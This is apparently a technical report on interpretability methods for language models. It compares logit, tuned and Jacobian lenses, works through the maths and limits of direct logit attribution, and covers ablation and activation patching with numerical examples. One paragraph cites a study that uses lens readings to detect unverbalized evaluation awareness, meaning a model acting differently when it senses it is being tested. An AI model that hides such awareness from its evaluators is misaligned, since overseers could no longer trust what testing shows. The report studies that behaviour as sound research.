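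How much the lenses disagree depends on depth. In roughly the first third of the network, all three gave noisy or uninformative readings and almost never agreed on the top word. Yet the directions that the logit lens and tuned lens assign to the same word had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's constant term, its readings became almost identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better forecasts at these depths therefore came from a constant that is the same for every prompt. This gives some support to the idea that the frequent words Gupta and colleagues found in early layers came partly from the lens, though they studied different models.

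Between layers 38 and 58, the Jacobian lens began to show intermediate words that the logit lens mostly missed. The cosine similarity between the two lenses' directions for the same word rose from near zero to about 0.7, but their top words still rarely matched. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the lenses can easily rank different words first. From about layer 62, the Jacobian and logit lenses converged, while the tuned lens continued to return the eventual output. All three agreed in the last few layers.

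The Jacobian lens may give noise in the first third of the layers because the early states contain nothing that the model could put into words, or because they contain it in a form that the lens can't decode. One experiment suggests that the boundary at least partly reflects a change in the model. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They then measured, without a lens, how close the resulting states were to those produced by each country's embedding alone. In early layers, the states followed the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, where the Jacobian lens starts to give sensible words, they were close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed. The model's processing does change at that depth, but the early states could still contain content that the lens misses.

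### Limits and outside tests

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token, so it can't directly identify a concept that takes several tokens. On a prompt that required the intermediate concept "photosynthesis", its closest result was the fragment "phot". Across 126 such prompts, with intermediate words of one to four tokens, it was much less successful on longer words. Gurnee and colleagues built another lens from the average states just before chosen words. It handled longer words about as well as short ones but sometimes gave the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does.

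A reading is also a flat list, so it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't interpret some readings, even at depths where the lens usually works, and can't tell whether these are noise or content they don't recognise.

Tests on other models have given mixed results so far. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model, in the collection to which Dehaene and colleagues contributed. *JLence*, a public code project, reimplements the method for four open models with about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians agree to within about 1 to 2 per cent with the effects of actual small changes to the states, which checks the calculation but not what the words mean.

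*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares readings from several open models. In Qwen3.6-27B, on text about the thud of a boot hitting a ball-like object, the Jacobian lens gave "football" a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned punctuation and fragments with probabilities near zero. In Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same layers several times, both lenses ranked football-related words first on another prompt. The Jacobian lens's advantage seems to vary by model, although these are single examples.

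*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives the lens a harder test, using its readings just before a model's answer to predict whether the model will produce a particular marker. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the marker scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The median over four benchmarks was 0.531 with Anthropic's method of scoring the words and 0.717 with a larger word list, though one benchmark stayed near chance even with the larger list. The lens was the same, so much of the result depended on which words the researchers counted.

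### What "Texas" means under each lens

In the earlier example, a middle state encodes Texas and a request for a capital, and a later layer combines them into "Austin". The logit lens returns "Texas" from the middle state only if the Texas direction already matches the output format. Even then, the result is what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing, which never happens in ordinary use.

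The tuned lens probably returns "Austin", a good forecast that can hide the intermediate step. The Jacobian lens probably returns "Texas", because the Texas direction promotes that word on average across contexts. This doesn't mean the model is about to output "Texas" on this prompt. Similarly, when the Jacobian lens put "Dallas" first in Gemma-3-4B-it, the model was not necessarily about to give a wrong answer.

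Each lens measures something different about the state, so these readings do not contradict one another. *Patchscopes*, a 2024 framework by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, provides a fourth kind of reading. A researcher takes a vector from the middle of one run, inserts it into a run on another prompt, and lets the model continue the text. If the second prompt asks for a description, a vector that contains Texas might produce "a state in the southern United States". The result shows what the model generates from the vector in that new context, so it can change with the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express longer phrases than a list of tokens can, but require more computation and are more likely to produce text with no basis in the original vector.

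### Whether a prediction exists apart from a lens

One could argue from this that a middle layer has no prediction of its own. A prediction is a probability distribution over tokens, and a middle layer's vector needs some map to convert it into one. Several reasonable maps exist, and they give different distributions for the same vector.

The model itself turns a layer's states into a prediction by running the rest of the network. Applied to the states at all positions in a layer, this map always returns the model's final output, so every layer would have the same prediction. To get a prediction specific to an intermediate layer, we must leave out or approximate some of the remaining computation, and each lens does this differently. On this view, the claim "the model predicts Texas at layer 25" is incomplete unless we name the lens.

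The argument is stronger because results also depend on choices within a single type of lens. When Yan and colleagues built the Jacobian lens from only the strongest fifth of position pairs, intermediate words appeared in its top ten more often on average over six tasks, though not on multi-step facts. Ostrow and colleagues add a parameter $\omega$ that weights later positions by a repeating pattern instead of equally. In their small transformers, changing $\omega$ changed which hidden variable dominated the lens. Setting $\omega = 0$ recovers the original version, but the model doesn't require that choice.

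The main reply is that a reading can depend on the lens and still reflect something real. Each lens applies the same map to a layer on every prompt, unlike a matrix invented to turn one chosen vector into "Texas". If a fixed map returns "Mars" when the answer depends on Mars and other words when it doesn't, the layer's states must differ according to whether the answer depends on Mars.

Agreement between lenses adds to this evidence, but not in the last few layers, where all three must converge because they use the same unembedding and are close to the output. The Jacobian lens and the logit lens also both show "Mars" well before the end, which is stronger evidence because they could have differed there. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses made little apparent difference to its results, though this was an exploratory check on 100 prompts with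 only one random seed.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses by intervention. On two-step prompts, they removed each lens's direction for the intermediate word from the stream. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's. Swapping one intermediate concept for another along the Jacobian lens's directions also often changed the answer to match the new concept. Part of this advantage comes from the lens's design, because its directions are chosen by their average effect on the output. But that average is taken over other text, so it did not guarantee that the intermediate word's direction would affect the answer on these prompts.

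*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the two older lenses as largely useless for interventions. That seems too strong, because removing their directions still had about half the effect.

The reply shows that some readings reflect real states, as the first claim behind an attribution requires. It doesn't show that each layer has a single prediction. A state can contain Texas, the request for a capital and early signs of "Austin" at once, and an intervention on any of these might change the answer. Agreement and interventions can confirm that each item is present, but they don't determine which one to call the layer's prediction.

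The choice of lens also affects which component gets credit for a prediction. Suppose a head writes the Texas direction into the residual stream. The head adds the same vector whichever lens we use, but that write supports "Texas" under the Jacobian lens and may support "Austin" under the tuned lens, because it helps to forecast that answer. It may support neither word under the logit lens if the direction is not yet in the output format.

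## Dividing a reading among components: direct logit attribution

The second claim behind an attribution is that a reading can be divided into shares due to individual components. Researchers usually compute these shares by direct logit attribution, which scores a component by passing its output alone through the unembedding, with the normalisation factor fixed at its value from the model's run.

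### Shares of the final output

Let $w_c$ be the write of component $c$ at the last position, with the embedding counted as the first write, so that $h_L = \sum_c w_c$. Most of the final normalisation is linear. We can combine LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean and its learned rescaling of each entry into one fixed matrix $G$. The remaining step is division by the scale $\sigma(h_L)$, a standard deviation in LayerNorm and a root mean square in RMSNorm. If $U_v$ is the column of $W_U$ for token $v$, then

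$$\text{logit}_v = \frac{1}{\sigma(h_L)} \sum_c w_c\, G\, U_v$$

LayerNorm's learned shift adds a constant to each logit, which belongs to no component. RMSNorm has no such shift.

Once we treat $\sigma(h_L)$ as a known number, each term depends on a single write. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) derive this form for a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They show that a layer's term is its direct effect with the scale frozen, which is the amount the logit would lose if the layer had written zero and everything else had stayed the same.

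The logit of a single token is an awkward target, because a write can earn a large share by raising every logit equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. McGrath and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. A logit difference avoids it too. With $d = G(U_t - U_s)$, the share of component $c$ in the preference for token $t$ over token $s$ is

$$\frac{w_c\, d}{\sigma(h_L)}$$

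Ferrando and colleagues, in their primer, interpret a positive value to mean that the component promotes $t$ more than $s$. The value depends on which token is chosen as $s$. Suppose that a head adds 3 to the logits of both "Austin" and "Houston" and nothing to that of "Chicago". It contributes 3 to the logit difference between "Austin" and "Chicago" but 0 to the difference between "Austin" and "Houston". A researcher who made only the second comparison would overlook a head that may have narrowed the answer to cities in Texas.

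Some work leaves out the normalisation altogether, including Wendler's *Direct logit attribution* (2024) and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). Leaving out the scale multiplies every share on a prompt by the same number, so the components keep their ranking, but it distorts comparisons between prompts because their scales differ. Leaving out $G$ as well can change the ranking, since $G$ stretches some dimensions more than others.

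### Shares of a reading at a middle layer

For a logit-lens reading at layer $l$, the sum stops at the writes made so far, and the scale is that of the middle state:

$$\text{reading}_l = \frac{1}{\sigma(h_l)} \sum_{c \le l} w_c\, d$$

*Surrogate Fidelity* says that the logit lens takes the running total and direct logit attribution takes the individual terms. The two also differ in scale. For example, suppose that four writes precede layer $l$, where the scale is 2, that the later layers add 8 to the preference for "Austin" over "Houston", and that the final scale is 4.

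| Write | Score before scaling | Share at layer $l$ | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Head A | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| MLP B | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Head C | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Later layers | +8 | – | +2 |
| Total | | +2 | +3 |

At layer $l$, head A contributes +2 to a reading of +2, a share of 100 per cent. MLP B's share is 50 per cent, which cancels the shares of −25 per cent each from the embedding and head C. Without B, the reading would be +1 if the scale stayed the same, so a share of 100 per cent doesn't mean that the other components had no effect.

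Head A's write stays the same after layer $l$, but its share of the output is only +1 because the scale has doubled. Under the logit lens, this shrinks the shares of all earlier writes by the same factor, so A's share remains twice B's at every later layer. A fall in A's share from one layer to the next is therefore not evidence of erasure, in which later layers remove a component's contribution.

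The same rescaling makes it risky to attribute a step in a curve of lens readings to the layers where it occurs. Between layer $l$ and the output, the reading rises by only 1 even though the later layers contribute +2, because the growing scale reduces the contribution of the earlier writes from +2 to +1.

### Why probabilities do not divide

Shares add up in logits but not in probabilities, which are what people usually want to explain. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and two heads each add 4, after scaling, to the logit difference in favour of the first. The total is 8, so the first token has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-8}) \approx 0.9997$. If we remove one head, the difference falls to 4 and the probability to 0.982, a loss of 0.018. If we remove both, the probability falls to 0.5, a loss of 0.50. The losses from removing each head separately add up to about 0.035, much less than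 the loss from removing both.

Adding the heads one at a time doesn't solve the problem. The first raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.982, and the second raises it only to 0.9997, so two identical heads would get different credits, 0.48 for whichever we add first and 0.018 for the other. In logits, each head adds 4 in either order.

Taking the logarithm of one probability isn't enough either. *Surrogate Fidelity* writes it as

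$$\log P(t) = \text{logit}_t - \log \sum_v e^{\text{logit}_v}$$

The second term involves every token in the vocabulary and isn't linear in the writes. But it is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the log-odds between two tokens, which equal the difference between their logits.

This limits what we can infer about behaviour from a share. A share of +4 can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to nearly 1, or barely change it if it is already 0.98.

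### What freezing the scale leaves out

The shares so far use the scale recorded on the original run. If we remove head C in the example, the score before scaling rises from 4 to 5, so the reading at layer $l$ becomes 2.5 if we keep the scale at 2. But the scale also depends on C's write. If that write pointed partly against the others, removing it would make the vector longer and the scale larger. With a scale of 2.2, the new reading is $5/2.2 \approx 2.27$, so removing C raises the reading by only 0.27, about half of the 0.5 that direct logit attribution predicts.

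We can write the error for any component. Let $\sigma$ be the original scale and $\sigma'$ the scale without component $c$. The true contribution, meaning the reading with the component minus the reading without it, exceeds the attributed share by

$$(h_l - w_c)\, d\, \left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)$$

For C this is $5 \times (1/2 - 1/2.2) \approx 0.23$. The first factor is the score of everything except the component, so a component that contributes a small share of a large total can have a large relative error even if it barely changes the scale.

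One way to test how much this matters is to build a model without the division. Before *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), the only available language models without normalisation were tiny, such as one with four layers. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended that work to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the scale with a fixed average and fine-tuned each model on a small amount of web text. Removing every normalisation at once damaged the models irreparably, so they removed them one at a time, training until the loss settled before removing the next.

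The resulting models predicted text nearly as well as the best comparison model of the same size, with losses about 0.03 to 0.10 higher on a filtered version of the Pile, a standard text collection. On the unfiltered version, the largest model's average loss was 130, which Baroni and colleagues trace to a few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

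They then compared each attention head's direct logit attribution in GPT-2 Small with the direct effect of removing that head, this time recomputing the final scale. They measured the average gap between the two as a percentage of the average size of the direct effect, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Average error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
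| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | 58% | 39–75% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero is a consequence of the algebra. The comparison with the second row shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't remove the error.

Baroni and colleagues measured an error of about half the true effect on the raw logit of the correct token. An error that large would be serious, but the error in logit differences could be considerably smaller. A raw logit includes a part common to all tokens, and rescaling changes that part too, even though the shared part doesn't affect the probabilities.

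*Surrogate Fidelity* splits the effect of a change on log-odds into a direct term, computed with the original scale, and a term for the change in scale. In Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the scale term was 6.0 to 16.2 per cent as large as the direct term and opposed it in about half of cases. These measurements came from deleting parts of the prompt, which changes many writes at once, so neither study settles how large the error is for one head's logit difference in a recent model. When two components have similar shares, it would be sensible to recompute the scale before ranking them.

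### Components that work through the scale

Some components act mainly by changing the scale, and a frozen-scale attribution misses this effect. Suppose a neuron adds nothing directly to the logit difference in the earlier example but raises the final scale from 4 to 5. The output falls from +3 to $12/5 = 2.4$. The neuron's share is zero, even though it
 shrinks every other component's share by a fifth.

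GPT-2 appears to have neurons like this, which researchers call confidence neurons or entropy neurons. They are in the last MLP layer, have large output weights and change all the logits by about the same amount. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three in each version of GPT-2 Medium and replaced each one's activation with its average. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm, as we would expect if the neurons work by changing the scale. The effect was also much weaker in the fine-tuned model that kept LayerNorm, so fine-tuning may explain some of the difference.

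The models without LayerNorm also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the confidence neurons only partly explains this. Direct logit attribution is exact in the new models partly because they lack a mechanism that the original uses, so the shares it gives may not be right for the original GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using one model as a stand-in for the other.

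Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate on 480 prompts that require the model to choose the right person's name. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if an activation took its value from another prompt. Those gradients pass through the attention weights and neurons of all the later layers, which are also nonlinear. In direct logit attribution, the final normalisation is the only nonlinear step.

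### Shares under the other lenses

Direct logit attribution normally uses the logit lens's map. This report derives the corresponding shares for the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens from those lenses' formulas, and has no published measurements to support them.

Since the tuned lens's matrix $A_l$ is linear, it applies to each write separately:

$$\text{reading}_l = \frac{1}{\sigma(h_l A_l + b_l)} \Big( \sum_{c \le l} w_c A_l\, d + b_l\, d \Big)$$

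The last term comes from the lens's constant $b_l$ and belongs to no component. Before scaling, it is the same on every prompt, so it can't show how the model processed a particular one. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's forecasts were better because of this constant, so an attribution there might assign much of a correct forecast to the lens itself.

Multiplying by $A_l$ can also change how the components rank. For example, the same four writes at layer $l$ might score −1 for the embedding, +1 for head A, +3 for MLP B and 0 for head C after the multiplication. If the constant scores +1 and the scale is again 2, the reading is still +2, but B now supplies +1.5 and A only +0.5, the same as the constant. Each division adds up correctly to the reading of its own lens.

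For the Jacobian lens, the share of a write is

$$\frac{w_c\, J_l^{\top} d}{\sigma(J_l h_l)}$$

where the transpose only adapts $J_l$ to the row vectors used here. The identity part of the Jacobian arises only at a write's own position, so we can split the averaged matrix into

$$J_l^{\top} = \alpha I + R_l$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight that the average gives to the current position, and $R_l$ is the average response of the later layers. A write's score is therefore $\alpha\, w_c d + w_c R_l d$. The first term is proportional to the write's score under the logit lens, and the second reflects what later layers tend to do with the write. A head that writes Texas in a form that the unembedding can't decode may get nothing from the first term and a large share of the reading from the second.

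A Jacobian-lens share thus already includes downstream effects, but averaged over other text. In the earlier example, a head that wrote the Texas direction would get most of its credit for "Texas", even on a prompt about the state's capital, where it promoted only "Austin".

Which effects count towards which component also depends on the layer where the reading is taken. Suppose an MLP in layer $l+1$ responds to head A. In a reading at layer $l$, the MLP's average response counts towards A's share, but in a reading taken after the MLP has written, its actual response counts towards the MLP's share. With the logit lens, A's share includes only A's own write at both layers.

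### Dividing an MLP layer into neurons

An MLP layer's write is the sum of its neurons' contributions $n_i w_i$, so its share divides in the same way. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, describe what one neuron does to the latent prediction. Leaving out the normalisation,

$$p(v) \propto e^{h\, U_v} \cdot e^{n_i w_i U_v}$$

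so each neuron multiplies the unnormalised probability of every token by its own factor. The exponent $n_i w_i U_v$ is the neuron's score for the token. Because $w_i$ is fixed, we can list the tokens that a neuron favours without running the model. In GPT-2, for example, one neuron's top tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi".

To find out how common such neurons are, Geva and colleagues picked ten random neurons from each layer of a 12-layer GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of a neuron's top 30 tokens. The table gives the percentage of top tokens that fit a pattern.

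| Vector | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of neurons | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Writes of whole MLP layers | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The neuron and layer figures leave out patterns of punctuation and common function words. With those included, whole layers reach 46 and 39.4 per cent. People can find patterns in almost any list of words, so the random vectors are a useful control, and the neurons clearly do better than they do. Even so, nearly two thirds of the GPT-2 neurons' top tokens fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some patterns because they saw the tokens without context.

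In a further experiment, increasing the weight of only ten neurons in GPT-2 reduced toxicity in its generated text by almost half. This suggests that a neuron's vocabulary list can be a useful guide to its effects.

Geva and colleagues also asked whether neurons mainly raise good candidates or lower bad ones. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they looked at the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer. When an MLP layer moved a token into first place permanently, these neurons gave it an average score of 1.3. When a leading token fell in rank, they gave it an average of 0.1, so other tokens must have overtaken it. In WikiLM, both averages were close to zero. They conclude that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens.

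That conclusion assumes that a score of zero is neutral, which isn't true under softmax. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and a neuron gives them scores of 1 and 3. Both scores are positive, but the first token's probability falls from 50 to 12 per cent. Raising one token's logit also gives the same probabilities as lowering all the others by the same amount. Logit differences avoid this ambiguity, but we can't tell from them whether a neuron promoted one token or suppressed the other.

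### Dividing a head by source token

An attention head's write is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, and this gives another exact division. Position $j$ supplies $a_{ij}\, \text{Norm}(h_j)\, W_{OV}$, so its share of the head's contribution to the final output is

$$\frac{a_{ij}\, \text{Norm}(h_j)\, W_{OV}\, d}{\sigma(h_L)}$$

apart from constant terms. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this division to study how models recall facts. On the Dallas prompt, it would separate what a head takes from the position of "Dallas" from what it takes from "capital".

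A position is not the same as a word, however. By the middle layers, the vector at "Dallas" may also contain information from "capital" and "state". Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, address this with a method called ALTI-Logit. It estimates how much each vector draws on each vector in the layer below, with weights that sum to one, and multiplies these weights across layers to get back to the input words. In their example, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is

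$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have". ALTI-Logit attributes this difference mainly to "report", the singular noun that determines the verb, although the plural "Impressionists" is closer. Across several sets of grammatical tests, both ALTI-Logit and the simpler division by position identified the relevant words more reliably than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. ALTI-Logit had an advantage when the relevant word was far from the prediction. In GPT-2 XL, the relevant words tended to contribute less when the model predicted the wrong form.

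These tests compare the shares with the words a grammarian would pick, but a model could reach the right form in another way. The link between the shares and the model's own errors is somewhat better evidence, because it doesn't require assuming that the model follows the grammatical rule.

The mixing step also assumes that a word's share of a vector is its share of that vector's effect on every logit. If "upon" makes up half of a vector, ALTI-Logit credits it with half of that vector's contribution to each logit. But a head could use only the half that came from another word, and then "upon" should get no credit. *DePass* (2025) instead splits the vector at each position into a separate vector for every input word and carries these through all the layers. The words' scores then add up to the logit, and two words with equal shares of a vector can still have different effects.

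Dividing a head's write by source position also takes the attention weights as given. On the Dallas prompt, "capital" might be why a head attends to "Dallas". If the head copies nothing from the position of "capital", that position gets no share of the head's write, even though the head would have written something else without "capital".

### An exact sum for a single input

Direct logit attribution freezes one nonlinear step. We can carry the division all the way back to the input by freezing the others as well. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* does this by fixing three things at their values on a given prompt: the normalisation scales, the attention weights and the nonlinear factors in the neurons' activation functions. The vector that goes into the unembedding is then a sum over the input embeddings $x_i$, each multiplied by its own matrix:

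$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i$$

The study covers models from six families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In tests of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the relative error of the sum was about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and about one part in a thousand in 16-bit.

The activation function swish shows why this works and what it leaves out. Swish multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1: $\text{swish}(x) = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x = 2$ the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we freeze the factor, we get the linear function $0.88x$, which matches swish at $x = 2$ but gives 0.88 at $x = 1$, where the true value is 0.73. The frozen function also mispredicts very small changes around 2, because its slope there is 0.88 while the slope of swish is 1.09. Similarly, the sum of the components' contributions is exact on the original prompt but can mispredict the effect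 of any change to the prompt, however small.

It also isn't the only exact sum. The output 1.76 is the product of 2 and 0.88, and both numbers depend on the input. Freezing the 0.88 assigns all the credit to the route through the 2. We could instead freeze the 2 and give the credit to whatever set the 0.88, and the total would still be 1.76. The same choice comes up in attention, where freezing the attention weights gives credit to what a head copies and none to what determined where it attends.

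## What it means for a component to cause a reading

The third claim behind an attribution is that the component with the largest share caused the reading. Shares come from a recording of a single run, so we have to change the component's write and recompute the later layers to test this claim.

### The forward pass as a causal model

McGrath and colleagues treat the forward pass, meaning one run of the transformer on a prompt, as a structural causal model. In such a model, functions compute each variable from others, except for external variables, whose values come from outside the model. Here the prompt is external, and the network computes the writes, the residual stream and the logits.

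The notation $\text{do}(Z = z')$ means replacing the function that computes $Z$ with the constant $z'$ and leaving every other function unchanged. This differs from finding a prompt on which $Z$ happens to equal $z'$. A head might write nothing in favour of "Texas" on a prompt about Chicago, but many other components would also write differently there. If we instead set the head's write to zero on the Dallas prompt, only that write and whatever depends on it can change.

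Causal analysis is usually hard because nobody knows the functions relating the variables and experiments are expensive. In a neural network, as McGrath and colleagues point out, we know every function exactly and can repeat an experiment as often as we like. The difficulty is the enormous number of variables, most of which have no obvious meaning.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Let $Y$ be the target, such as the logit difference between "Texas" and "Illinois" in a reading. Let $z$ be a component's original write and $z'$ its replacement. $M$ stands for all the other components that contribute to the target, with original writes $m$ and writes $m'$ after the change to $Z$. Then

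$$\text{total effect} = Y - Y(\text{do}(Z = z'))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y - Y(\text{do}(Z = z',\ M = m))$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y - Y(\text{do}(Z = z,\ M = m'))$$

The total effect of replacing a component's write includes how later components respond to the change. The direct effect excludes those responses by holding the other components at their original values. The indirect effect keeps the component's original write and changes only the responses. Each effect is the target's original value minus its value after the change, so a positive effect means that the original write raised the target compared with the replacement. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order.

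These definitions show why direct logit attribution gives a direct effect. Before the change, the reading is $h_l\, d / \sigma$, where $d$ is the direction for the logit difference and $\sigma$ is the normalisation scale. If we replace the write $w_c$ with $w_c'$ and hold the scale and all the other writes fixed, the reading becomes $(h_l - w_c + w_c')\, d / \sigma$. The direct effect is therefore

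$$\frac{(w_c - w_c')\, d}{\sigma}$$

Zero ablation sets $w_c'$ to zero, which leaves $w_c\, d / \sigma$. This is exactly the component's share.

A component can have a direct effect only on readings at its own token position. A head that writes at "Dallas" has no direct effect on the reading at "is", because a later attention head must carry the information there. The first head's share of that reading is therefore zero, even if the reading depends on it completely.

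### Two targets and four attributions

The target can be the reading at layer $l$ or the final output. A component has a direct and a total effect on each, which gives it four attributions. In an example where every scale is 1, a head writes +1 in favour of "Texas" over "Illinois". An MLP before layer $l$ writes twice as much as the head, and a layer after $l$ removes five sixths of the score in the stream.

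| Score for "Texas" over "Illinois" | Original run | Head set to zero, other writes held fixed | Head set to zero, other writes recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reading at layer $l$ | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| Later layer | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Final output | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The head's direct effect on the reading is $3 - 2 = 1$ and its total effect is $3 - 0 = 3$, so its indirect effect is +2. On the output, its direct effect is $0.5 - (-0.5) = 1$ and its total effect is 0.5, so its indirect effect is −0.5. The indirect effect on the output is negative because the later layer removes more than the MLP adds.

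In this example, the MLP contributes more to the reading, but the head has the larger causal effect. The MLP supplies 2 of the reading's 3 points and the head supplies 1. Setting the MLP to zero would lower the reading by 2, while setting the head to zero would lower it by 3, because this also removes the MLP's contribution. The two total effects add up to 5, more than the whole reading, because both include the MLP's 2 points. Total effects therefore measure how much the reading depends on each component, but they do not divide it into shares.

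Researchers often compare direct logit attribution with ablation, and it matters that both have the same target. The reading depended on the head three times as much as the head's share of 1 indicated, but the later layer hid this. Comparing that share with the head's total effect on the output, 0.5, would wrongly suggest that the head mattered less than its share.

Even with the Jacobian lens, measuring a component's total effect on a reading at layer $l$ requires an intervention. The effect depends on how the layers before $l$ respond on the given prompt, and the lens includes only the average responses of layers after $l$.

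### What to put in place of a write

Every effect compares the original write with some replacement. Suppose that a head's write scores +4 for "Texas" over "Illinois" on the Dallas prompt and +3 on average over many prompts. With a scale of 1, its direct effect is 4 if the replacement is zero and 1 if the replacement is the head's average write. The effect is larger against zero because it includes a preference for "Texas" that the head adds on almost every prompt, while the comparison with the average measures what the head adds because of this prompt.

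Zero ablation is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning for most components, and later layers may rely on a component's average write as a constant. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2 Small and used mean ablation, which replaces a write with its average over a reference set. This removes the information that varies within the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters. Their prompts all repeated a name, and averaging over them would have kept the information that a name was repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

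An average of many vectors may be unlike any single vector that the component writes. Resample ablation avoids this by substituting a vector that the component wrote on another prompt. Results can vary widely between replacements, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 for each ablation.

Even a zero ablation is easy to get wrong in code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed part of the attention block's output in GPT-2 Small. By that point, a matrix had mixed the outputs of all the heads, so the program removed a little of every head's output. Huang compared it with a correct version on a word-copying task. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

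Huang chose the top five heads with the correct method on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. But the five heads also mattered for arithmetic, and the evidence that they mattered more for copying was weak and became weaker in a larger run. Four of the five were in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect almost everything that follows.

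### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching uses a second prompt that the researcher chooses. For the Dallas prompt, this could be the same sentence with "Chicago" in place of "Dallas". If we put a head's write from the Chicago run into the Dallas run, we learn whether the original write was necessary for "Texas". If we put its write from the Dallas run into the Chicago run, we learn whether that write is sufficient to produce "Texas" there. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the first direction noising and the second denoising.

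Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so patching a head that deals only with the word "capital" would have no effect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that represent its language.

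The two directions can give opposite answers. Let $A$ and $B$ be components with value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let the target be

$$Y = \alpha A + \beta B + \gamma AB$$

Noising $A$ while $B$ is 1 lowers the target by $\alpha + \gamma$. Denoising $A$ while $B$ is 0 raises it by $\alpha$.

| How $A$ and $B$ combine | $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$ | Effect of noising $A$ | Effect of denoising $A$ |
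|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both needed (AND) | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either enough (OR) | 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |

Denoising alone would miss $A$ when the model needs both components, and noising alone would miss it when either is enough. The difference comes from $\gamma$, which measures how much the effect of $A$ depends on the state of $B$. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) proves that patching estimates contain such interactions in general. The interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and almost vanish if the model is nearly linear between them. Changing the estimator or the unit of analysis can reduce them, but each remedy fails in predictable cases.

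Denoising can also hide the early part of a chain. In a made-up circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already contains the result of the head's copying. Restoring only the head's output doesn't work because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising one component at a time therefore identifies only the neuron, even though the original run needed both.

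Some experiments patch an entire residual state. In the opening example of *PatchLens*, Lincroft and colleagues take the state at "Tower" in layer 20 of a run about the Eiffel Tower and insert it into a run about the Colosseum. The model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". The inserted state contains the writes of every component up to that layer, so the result shows which layer and position hold the information, but not which components wrote it.

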